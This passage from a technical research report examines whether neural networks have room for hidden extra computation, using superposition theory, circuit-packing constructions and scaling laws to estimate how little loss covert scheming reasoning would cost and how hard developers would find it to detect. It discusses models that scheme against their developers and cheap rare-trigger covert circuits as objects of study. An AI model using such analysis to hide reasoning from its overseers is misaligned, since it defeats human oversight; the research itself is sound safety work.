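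An older experiment suggests that real and random content draw on the same limited capacity. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that when noise was mixed into the MNIST training data, it took a larger network to get the best validation performance. Its authors suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it learns from the real examples. But those networks learned both kinds of content together from the start, whereas a trained model would have to fit the random bits around what it has already learned.

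## How many separate computations can share one set of weights?

A network with room for more data doesn't necessarily have room for another computation. The lookup table in the first section used all of its storage but did no arithmetic. To estimate the room for computation, researchers ask how many small circuits fit into one network, where a circuit is a group of neurons and weights that does one job.

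### From holding features to computing with them

Superposition lets a layer hold far more features than it has dimensions, but computing with those features is harder. Suppose a network has to report, for every pair among 1,000 yes/no features, whether both are on. One ReLU neuron can do this for one pair by adding the two features and subtracting 1. Covering every pair this way takes 499,500 neurons.

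Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how the pairs of features can share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it turns on when at least two of its features are on. To check whether features 1 and 2 are both on, a later layer averages all the neurons that include both.

For example, suppose there are 5,000 neurons, and each includes any given feature with probability 1/10. About 50 neurons then include both feature 1 and feature 2. If only these two features are on, all 50 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If features 1 and 7 are on instead, only about five of the 50 output 1, because the others don't include feature 7, and the average is about 0.1. These 50 neurons, a hundredth of the total, are therefore enough to distinguish the two cases.

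This works only while few features are on. If 20 other features are on, a typical neuron includes two of them by chance. The average for features 1 and 2 is then about 1.1, although both are off.

Hänni and colleagues extend the method to deep networks and to inputs that are already in superposition. Because errors could grow exponentially with depth, the researchers add extra layers that reduce the interference. Apart from logarithmic factors, a network with *d* neurons per layer can then carry out about *d*^1.5 logical operations at each step, on nearly all inputs with few active features. For 10,000 neurons, that would be roughly a million operations.

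They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the answer for every pair readable. So if a later layer could read some result from a model's activations, that is weak evidence that the model uses that result.

### How far sharing can go

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved a limit by counting bits. Suppose a network must check a particular list of 1,000 pairs out of the 499,500 possible pairs. Naming one pair takes 18.9 bits, so there are about 2^18,900 possible lists. Each list needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least 18,900 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, that takes about 5,300 weights.

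The argument holds for any architecture, and a weaker version covers networks that sometimes make mistakes. A layer with *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. It can hold many more features than it can compute, because the number it can hold can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit also give an error-free construction that comes close to their limit, but it assumes that only a few features are active at once. Allowing *v* active features multiplies the size of the network it needs by roughly *v* · 2^*v* · log *m*, where *m* is the number of input features.

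The number of active features matters much more than the total. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, studied a single layer that checks every pair of features stored in one vector. If *k* of the *m* features are on, getting every answer right with high probability takes a vector with about

*k* · (3√(2 ln *k*) + √(2 ln *m*))²

dimensions. With 10 out of a million features on, this is about 1,370. Increasing the total to a billion features raises it only to 1,660, but doubling the number that are on raises it to 3,180. These figures are rough, because the formula is exact only in the limit of large *k* and *m*. It also leaves out the neurons that give the answers, one for each pair.

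### Packing whole circuits into a network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, replaced single logical operations with small networks that run over several layers. They concluded that the number of circuits that fit depends on the circuits' total parameter count, not their neuron count. Their calculation underestimated how much noise builds up from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrected the error.

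In the corrected construction, each neuron of a small circuit has copies on several neurons of the large network, and the large network averages over them to read its value. Different circuits share neurons, but any two circuits overlap very little. If the large network has *D* neurons per layer, each circuit has *d*, and at most *z* circuits run at once, the number that fits is about

*T* ≈ *D*² / (*z*² · *d*²),

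apart from logarithmic factors.

The limit comes from noise. Circuits share neurons, so a running circuit leaks some of its signal into circuits that are switched off. Those circuits' weights are still in place and pass some of the leaked signal back to the running circuits in the next layer. The squared error in a running circuit therefore grows by about *zTd*²/*D*² per layer, which depends on both the total number of circuits and the number running. To keep the noise from spreading further, every circuit has to ignore small inputs while it is off.

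*Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction with hand-set weights. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of four neurons each, compared with the 250 that would fit without sharing neurons. At each layer, a circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle if its on–off signal was on. The formula gives 62,500 circuits if only one runs at a time, but fitting even 557 was difficult.

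With one circuit running, the noise formula predicts a squared error of only about 0.009 per layer for a vector of length 1. The average circuit did better than guessing for the first four rotations but not the fifth. With two or three circuits running, it did better than guessing for three rotations. The worst circuits failed sooner. All 557 worked for two rotations with one circuit running and for one rotation with two running, but with three running, at least one failed at the first rotation.

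The errors grew faster than predicted because the noise became strong enough to switch on circuits that should have been off. Those circuits added more noise, which switched on more neurons. The post calls this a "seizure".

In the discussion below the post, one of its authors says that the construction works when *T* · (*d*/*D*)² is below about 0.004. For this network, that means 250 circuits, no more than would fit without sharing. If the same threshold holds for a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, it could contain 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing. (With only one circuit running at a time, the noise is avoidable. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a noise-free construction that can fit 64 very simple circuits into layers of 21 neurons.)

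### Why rarely used circuits are cheap

According to the formula for *T*, a circuit that runs on every input uses far more of a network's capacity than one that rarely runs. For a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, four neurons per circuit and ten circuits running on every input, the formula gives room for 62,500 circuits. Adding a circuit that runs on one input in a million takes up one of these places, while adding one that runs on every input raises *z* from 10 to 11 and reduces the total to about 51,700. The formula's constants are unreliable, but the proportions are still informative.

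A better design would give the constantly running circuit four neurons of its own, so that it doesn't interfere with the other circuits. The remaining 9,996 neurons then have room for about 62,450 circuits. The constantly running circuit still takes up as much room as 50 rare ones.

A rare circuit also needs something to switch it on. In the rotation experiment, two of each circuit's four neurons only carried the on–off signal, which the experimenters set by hand. In a real model, some other computation has to recognise the inputs that call for the circuit, and it may have to run all the time. Covert computation that starts only after a rare trigger could therefore take up little capacity, especially if the model already computes the trigger for other purposes. A model that reasoned about its training on every input would need permanent working space to do so.

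### What small networks learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might not find them. Evidence from small trained networks is mixed. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports that several of them send features through overlapping groups of neurons, much as one of Adler and Shavit's constructions does. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names partly used the mechanism that the researchers had built by hand, and partly a strategy without superposition.

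The network in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* learned to check all pairs of features, and it used every neuron for every pair. The construction that Hänni and colleagues proposed uses only a few neurons for each pair.

One-layer networks like this may be a poor guide to deep ones. The most damaging noise comes from circuits that are off and first appears in the second layer, so a one-layer network never has to suppress it. One author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports that in preliminary experiments, one-layer networks confined circuits to a few neurons only after she added noise to their inputs.

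The best-known example of many computations sharing one set of weights, called "compressed computation", turned out to be misleading. In 2025, researchers trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. The network appeared to perform 100 computations with 50 neurons, because it reached a lower loss than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest.

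*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to the network's residual connection, which carried the inputs past the neurons to the output and mixed a little of every input into the other outputs. The neurons lowered the loss by partly correcting this mixing. The advantage grew with the strength of the mixing and vanished without it.

Later experiments removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Training on the squared error still produced a network that handled half the inputs and ignored the others. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, produced a network that handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used a group of five to seven neurons, and the groups overlapped. Gradient descent can therefore find such a solution, but in this case whether it did depended on the loss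 function.

### Taking a language model apart

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to count the components of a trained model directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces are necessary for each input. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can in principle detect computation in superposition.

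*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies an improved decomposition method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces it was allowed, and the model needed an average of 205 of those used (2.1%) at each token position. Few pieces are therefore active at once, as the packing constructions require.

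But the total is far below what those constructions would allow. The model's 24 decomposed matrices have a combined rank of up to 24 × 768 = 18,432, so an ordinary singular value decomposition could give more pieces than were in use. *Rotations in Superposition* mentions similar early results for GPT-2 Small, where a layer rarely had more rank-1 pieces than neurons. Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on both studies, doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

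Gradient descent may be unable to find denser packings, or the models may not need them. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that many apparently separate abilities share parts. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both end in "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons to produce that answer. A low circuit count would suggest that training could still add many more circuits, but only if the models don't need denser packings.

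An exact copy of the model would also need more than 205 pieces. Keeping only the needed pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some ways of removing the supposedly unneeded pieces were also harmful. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging way, it changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

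The count could miss rarely used circuits. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues counted a piece as in use only if its average importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above one in a million, so a piece that the model needs on one token in ten million would be left out. The pieces also don't add up exactly to the original weights. Removing the remainder raised the average loss by only about 0.01, but it could still matter on a few unusual inputs.

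## How much loss would unneeded or covert computation cost?

The packing constructions suggest that a network may have room for many more circuits, but training may still remove a circuit that doesn't help. Whether it would remove a scheming model's extra reasoning depends on how much that reasoning raises the loss, and on how small an increase training can act on.

### What the extra reasoning involves

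Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three parts. The model has to work out that doing well in training will serve some later goal. It then has to keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. The third part, which is optional, is working against its developers while they still control it, which takes more reasoning and also lowers its reward directly.

The people most worried about scheming tend to expect it to take little extra computation. In their view, a capable model only has to notice that performing well in training serves its goal, and it can easily tell a real opportunity from a test. Carlsmith finds this more plausible for the initial decision to scheme than for checking whether an opportunity is real. Under close monitoring, a model would be like someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps, and thinking more about the traps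 would leave it less computation for its task.

Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to do well in training takes ten steps, and work on the task starts only afterwards, the decision uses 0.1% of the computation. A schemer can also have a simpler goal, since almost any long-term goal would lead to the same behavior in training. Carlsmith estimates that this saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The extra computation therefore seems to outweigh the saving in parameters, but Carlsmith thinks both could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. Overall, Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would turn a goal-directed model into a schemer, if the model is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation.

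The 0.1% figure assumes that the network can't work on its task during covert reasoning. But a transformer's layers are wide, so ten steps of covert reasoning could use a few neurons in each of ten layers while the other neurons work on the task. This would use some weights but take no extra time. If the network did have to pause the task, the loss could be far higher than 0.1%, because real networks are much shallower than Carlsmith's. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so ten steps at one per layer would use an eighth of its depth.

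### The case that training leaves no room

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their arguments is that a reasoner that could serve any goal has to use capacity to retain information irrelevant to its current goal, which a network trained as a whole for its task can do without. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to learn. Another of their arguments is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues.

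The counting argument for scheming holds that schemers are likely because so many different goals would lead to scheming. In the forum debate about Carlsmith's report, critics also used counting to argue against scheming, since every additional computation constrains the weights and so fewer settings can carry it out. Suppose only one in 2^1,000 settings that can do the task also contains the circuit for covert reasoning. Even if that circuit could work with any of a billion goals, the choice of goal would make up for only 30 of those 1,000 bits.

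This reply assumes that the circuit is extra. Defenders of the original argument say that a model has to work out what gets rewarded in training anyway, and that reasoning from a long-term goal might be an easy way to do it. A comment below the essay adds that a very powerful model would already be able to plan and deceive, whatever its goals. Covert computation could then reuse abilities the model already needs for its task, and a few bits can be enough to change how the model uses them. The commenter accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thinks this might be only "infinitesimal" evidence against scheming.

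The argument from shallow networks applies mainly to reasoning within a single pass through the layers. Models now reason at length by writing out intermediate steps, which gives them many passes. But written reasoning appears in the output, so it isn't covert in the sense used here unless its meaning is hidden.

More recent accounts put less weight on speed alone and more on disuse. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a schemer may never need to do anything in training except earn reward. Any circuitry for behaving differently in other circumstances would then go unused and may degrade. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, adds that this could leave a model that pursues reward, or influence over its own future use, as an end in itself. That model would still be misaligned, but it would not need to reason from a distant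 goal to the need to perform well. The first post also notes that training doesn't optimise behavior arbitrarily hard, so a motivation that is slightly worse for performance can survive.

The research group EleutherAI has made the only attempt so far to measure the demands that misaligned behavior places on a network's weights. It used a method from *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), which estimates the share of random starting weights that would behave almost exactly like a given trained network. For the language model Pythia-31M, this share is about one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits. EleutherAI applied the method to models that other researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If these models needed more elaborate computation, random changes to their weights should have disturbed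 their behavior more than similar changes disturbed that of aligned models. On average the changes disturbed it slightly less, and the measure was poor at telling the two kinds of model apart.

This is only weak evidence that misalignment uses little capacity. A circuit that needed an extra 1,000 bits of capacity would change a total of 1.2 billion bits by less than a millionth, far too little for such a rough estimate to detect. Models trained to misbehave may also differ from models that came to scheme on their own.

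### Capacity in a full network

If a network has no spare capacity, anything useless to the task displaces something useful. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how this happens when features share the dimensions of a layer. They define the capacity that feature *i* takes up as

*Cᵢ* = (*wᵢ* · *wᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*wᵢ* · *wⱼ*)²,

where *wᵢ* is the vector that represents the feature, and the sum runs over all features, including *i*. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five together have a capacity of 2, which is the number of dimensions. The total can never be higher than that.

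The loss is lowest when adding a little capacity to any partly represented feature would reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. A very important feature gets a whole dimension because, all the way up to a capacity of 1, giving it more capacity reduces the loss more than giving that capacity to other features. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss less than adding it to a partly represented feature would.

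Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a small network that has to calculate the sum of *vᵢxᵢ*², where *xᵢ* is a feature's value and *vᵢ* is its importance. Suppose four features with importances of 3, 1, 1 and 0.1 share two dimensions. Each feature is usually close to zero but occasionally large (a fourth moment of 11, compared with 3 for a bell curve). By their formulas, the best network gives the first feature a whole dimension, the next two half a dimension each and the last one nothing. Its average squared error is 3.43, of which 0.1 comes from leaving out the last feature. If something useless to the task took up a tenth of a dimension, the lowest possible error would rise to 4.03.

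In this sense, any computation in a full network takes capacity that could have reduced the loss elsewhere. The rule of equal gains doesn't depend on the exact definition of capacity, as long as more capacity never does harm and the network can divide it up in any way. But the rule describes the best possible network, and training often produces something worse. The inactive neurons and duplicated alphabets described earlier took up capacity that a better solution would have used. Even in a full network, giving up a little capacity may raise the loss very little, because the most valuable features get capacity first and the next one may be worth almost nothing.

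### A price from scaling laws

Scaling laws make it possible to estimate that price for a large language model. They describe the loss as approximately

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Suppose covert computation takes over a fraction *f* of the parameters and contributes nothing to the task. Only *N*(1 − *f*) parameters are then left for the task, which multiplies the second term by (1 − *f*)^(−*a*). For small *f* this is about 1 + *af*, so the loss rises by about

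*f* · *a* · *A*/*N*^*a*.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted *A* = 406 and *a* = 0.34 to the results of their Chinchilla experiments. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *A*/*N*^*a* is 0.083 nats. Giving up 1% of the parameters raises the loss by about 0.0003 nats per token, and giving up 0.1% raises it by about 0.00003. These increases are this report's estimates, not published results.

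*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the law to 240 data points from the original experiments and found *a* = 0.348 and *A* of about 482. With these values, diverting one percent of the parameters raises the loss by 0.00028 nats, the same as before to two digits. The exponent for data changed much more, from 0.285 to 0.366, but it doesn't enter this calculation.

The table shows the estimated cost in millionths of a nat per token, using the 2022 values.

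| Parameters in the model | Cost of 1% | Cost of 0.1% | Cost of 70 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,200 | 120 | 8,400 |
| 70 billion | 280 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 trillion | 115 | 11 | 0.8 |

The last column matters most if covert reasoning needs a circuit of a fixed size, however large the model is. Each tenfold increase in the model's parameters reduces the loss added by such a circuit by a factor of about 22. By this estimate, a 70-million-parameter circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model would add about 0.00003 nats per token. That circuit would have more parameters than the entire four-layer language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed.

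We can use the same conversion from weights to loss for Carlsmith's two quantities. In a transformer that uses all its weights on every token, computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Using 0.1% of the computation for scheming should therefore raise the loss about as much as removing 0.1% of the weights, or 0.00003 nats in a 70-billion-parameter model. Saving 0.0001% of the parameters would lower the loss by 0.00000003 nats. The increase is a thousand times larger than the reduction, as in Carlsmith's comparison, but it is only about one five-hundredth of the 0.0139 nats that Cheng, Tian and colleagues counted as a clear gain.

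### What the price assumes

The estimate treats a network with 1% of its weights taken up by unneeded or covert computation as if it had been 1% smaller from the start of training. The loss would rise by more than estimated if the computation displaced something essential, and would not rise at all if it used weights that training had left unused.

It also accounts only for parameters. Covert reasoning that delayed the task's own computation would leave fewer layers for the task, and reasoning that ran on every input would add interference to the residual stream. Sharing neurons with other circuits could reduce the added loss, particularly for a circuit that rarely runs.

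The scaling law describes loss on ordinary text, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning, where a small distraction could turn a correct answer into a wrong one and lose the whole reward. The law also has separate terms for parameters and data, so the estimated increase in loss is the same after 1 trillion training tokens as after 15 trillion. That would be wrong if very long training uses up a network's spare capacity. For a model with a trillion parameters, the estimate also extends the law to a size well beyond that of the models used to fit it.

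A few training runs would not be enough to confirm an increase in loss this small. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives a standard error of 0.02 for the exponent *a*. If *A* stayed fixed, raising *a* by that much would reduce the estimated increase by more than a third, though in practice *A* and *a* tend to rise together and largely offset each other. The usual method of fitting these laws, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), treats a misfit as large once it exceeds about 0.1% of the loss. For a loss of 2 nats this is 0.002 nats, seven times the increase from having 1% fewer parameters. That increase is calculated from the slope of a smooth curve fitted to many models, and individual models can easily lie further from the curve than the size of the increase.

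### Why 3.6 minus 1 isn't the free space

Subtracting the 1 bit per parameter that describes a compute-optimal model from the 3.6 bits it could memorise seems to be a simpler way to find out how much room covert computation would have. The subtraction would leave 72% of the storage capacity free.

If 72% of a 70-billion-parameter model were free, a 19-billion-parameter model should do just as well on the same data. Both versions of the scaling law predict that the smaller model's loss would be about 0.046 nats higher. Some of this difference may arise because smaller networks are harder to train, rather than because they lack storage. But in that case the additional weights were still useful during training, so covert computation could not have occupied them from the start without raising the loss.

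The subtraction fails because a network's weights have to store everything in a form that works immediately, which can take far more space than a short description. The receiver of the 1-bit code has to train the student again, which the finished network can't do each time it processes a token. The layer that copies 1,000 numbers is an extreme case. A few dozen bits describe its million weights, so the subtraction would count almost all of its capacity as free, even though the layer needs every weight.

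The two figures also come from different networks and different kinds of content. With Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter for facts, the same subtraction would leave only 1 bit. The description length is only an upper limit, so the result could be wrong in either direction. Even a correct figure in bits would not measure room for computation.

### Who has to be able to measure the cost?

Whether a loss increase of 0.00003 nats matters depends on who or what has to act on it. To detect covert computation from the loss, developers would have to compare models with and without that computation, but two models can also have slightly different losses because they started from different random weights or were trained on the data in a different order.

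Developers rarely train a model with 70 billion parameters more than once, so it is hard to say how large this variation is at that size. If its standard deviation were 0.001 nats, they would need about 100 runs of each kind for a difference of 0.00028 nats to reach twice its standard error, and about 10,000 of each kind for a difference of 0.000028 nats. They would also need to know beforehand which models were free of covert computation, which is what the comparison is meant to determine.

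Getting enough test text is a much smaller problem. If two models' losses on the same token typically differ by 0.3 nats, then 100 million independent tokens are enough to measure their average difference to within 0.00003 nats. This would reliably show which model has the lower loss, but not whether covert computation or the random seed caused the difference.

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so variation between finished runs doesn't hinder it. Suppose that turning a circuit down slightly would lower the loss by an average of 0.00003 nats per unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per unit from token to token. Averaging over *n* tokens reduces the noise to 0.1/√*n*, so the slope becomes as large as the noise after about 11 million tokens. A compute-optimal run for a 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 trillion. Training can therefore act on increases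 in loss that no evaluator could find by comparing the losses of finished models.

A consistent slope may still have little effect before training ends. Suppose an output has to equal 1, and the network can produce it as *p* + *q*, where *p* is a direct route and *q* a route through unneeded reasoning. If the second route costs 0.00003 nats per unit, the loss is

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + 0.00003*q*.

Starting from *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, plain gradient descent shifts the work from *q* to *p*. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes almost 7 million steps, more than a typical training run has. Adam divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, so it could make the shift much faster.

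The shift is possible only because the direct route already exists. The scaling-law figure estimates how much the weights would lower the loss if the network used them for something else. Gradient descent moves them to that better use only if a small change to the weights already brings part of the benefit. If the better use requires a whole new circuit, and half of that circuit doesn't lower the loss, the gradient doesn't point towards it. The unneeded computation could then remain even if reusing its weights would lower the loss by much more than 0.00003 nats.

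Weight decay shrinks weights even where the loss has no slope. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by 0.003%, so after 100,000 steps a weight that no gradient maintains has 5% of its original size. This gives some support to the idea that unused circuitry shrinks away. The effect doesn't depend on whether the network is short of capacity, but it is weaker if the learning rate falls during training or if the circuit shares its weights with something useful.

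Neither argument settles what happens to the reasoning of an actual schemer, because that reasoning affects its performance. The model does well in training because it has concluded that doing well serves its goal, so weakening the reasoning could at first make its performance worse. The gradient would then maintain the circuit, even if a network without it could reach a slightly lower loss. Carlsmith mentions a possible exception, in which the model stores the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Training could then strengthen the stored conclusion directly, and the goal that first led to it would no longer affect the loss.
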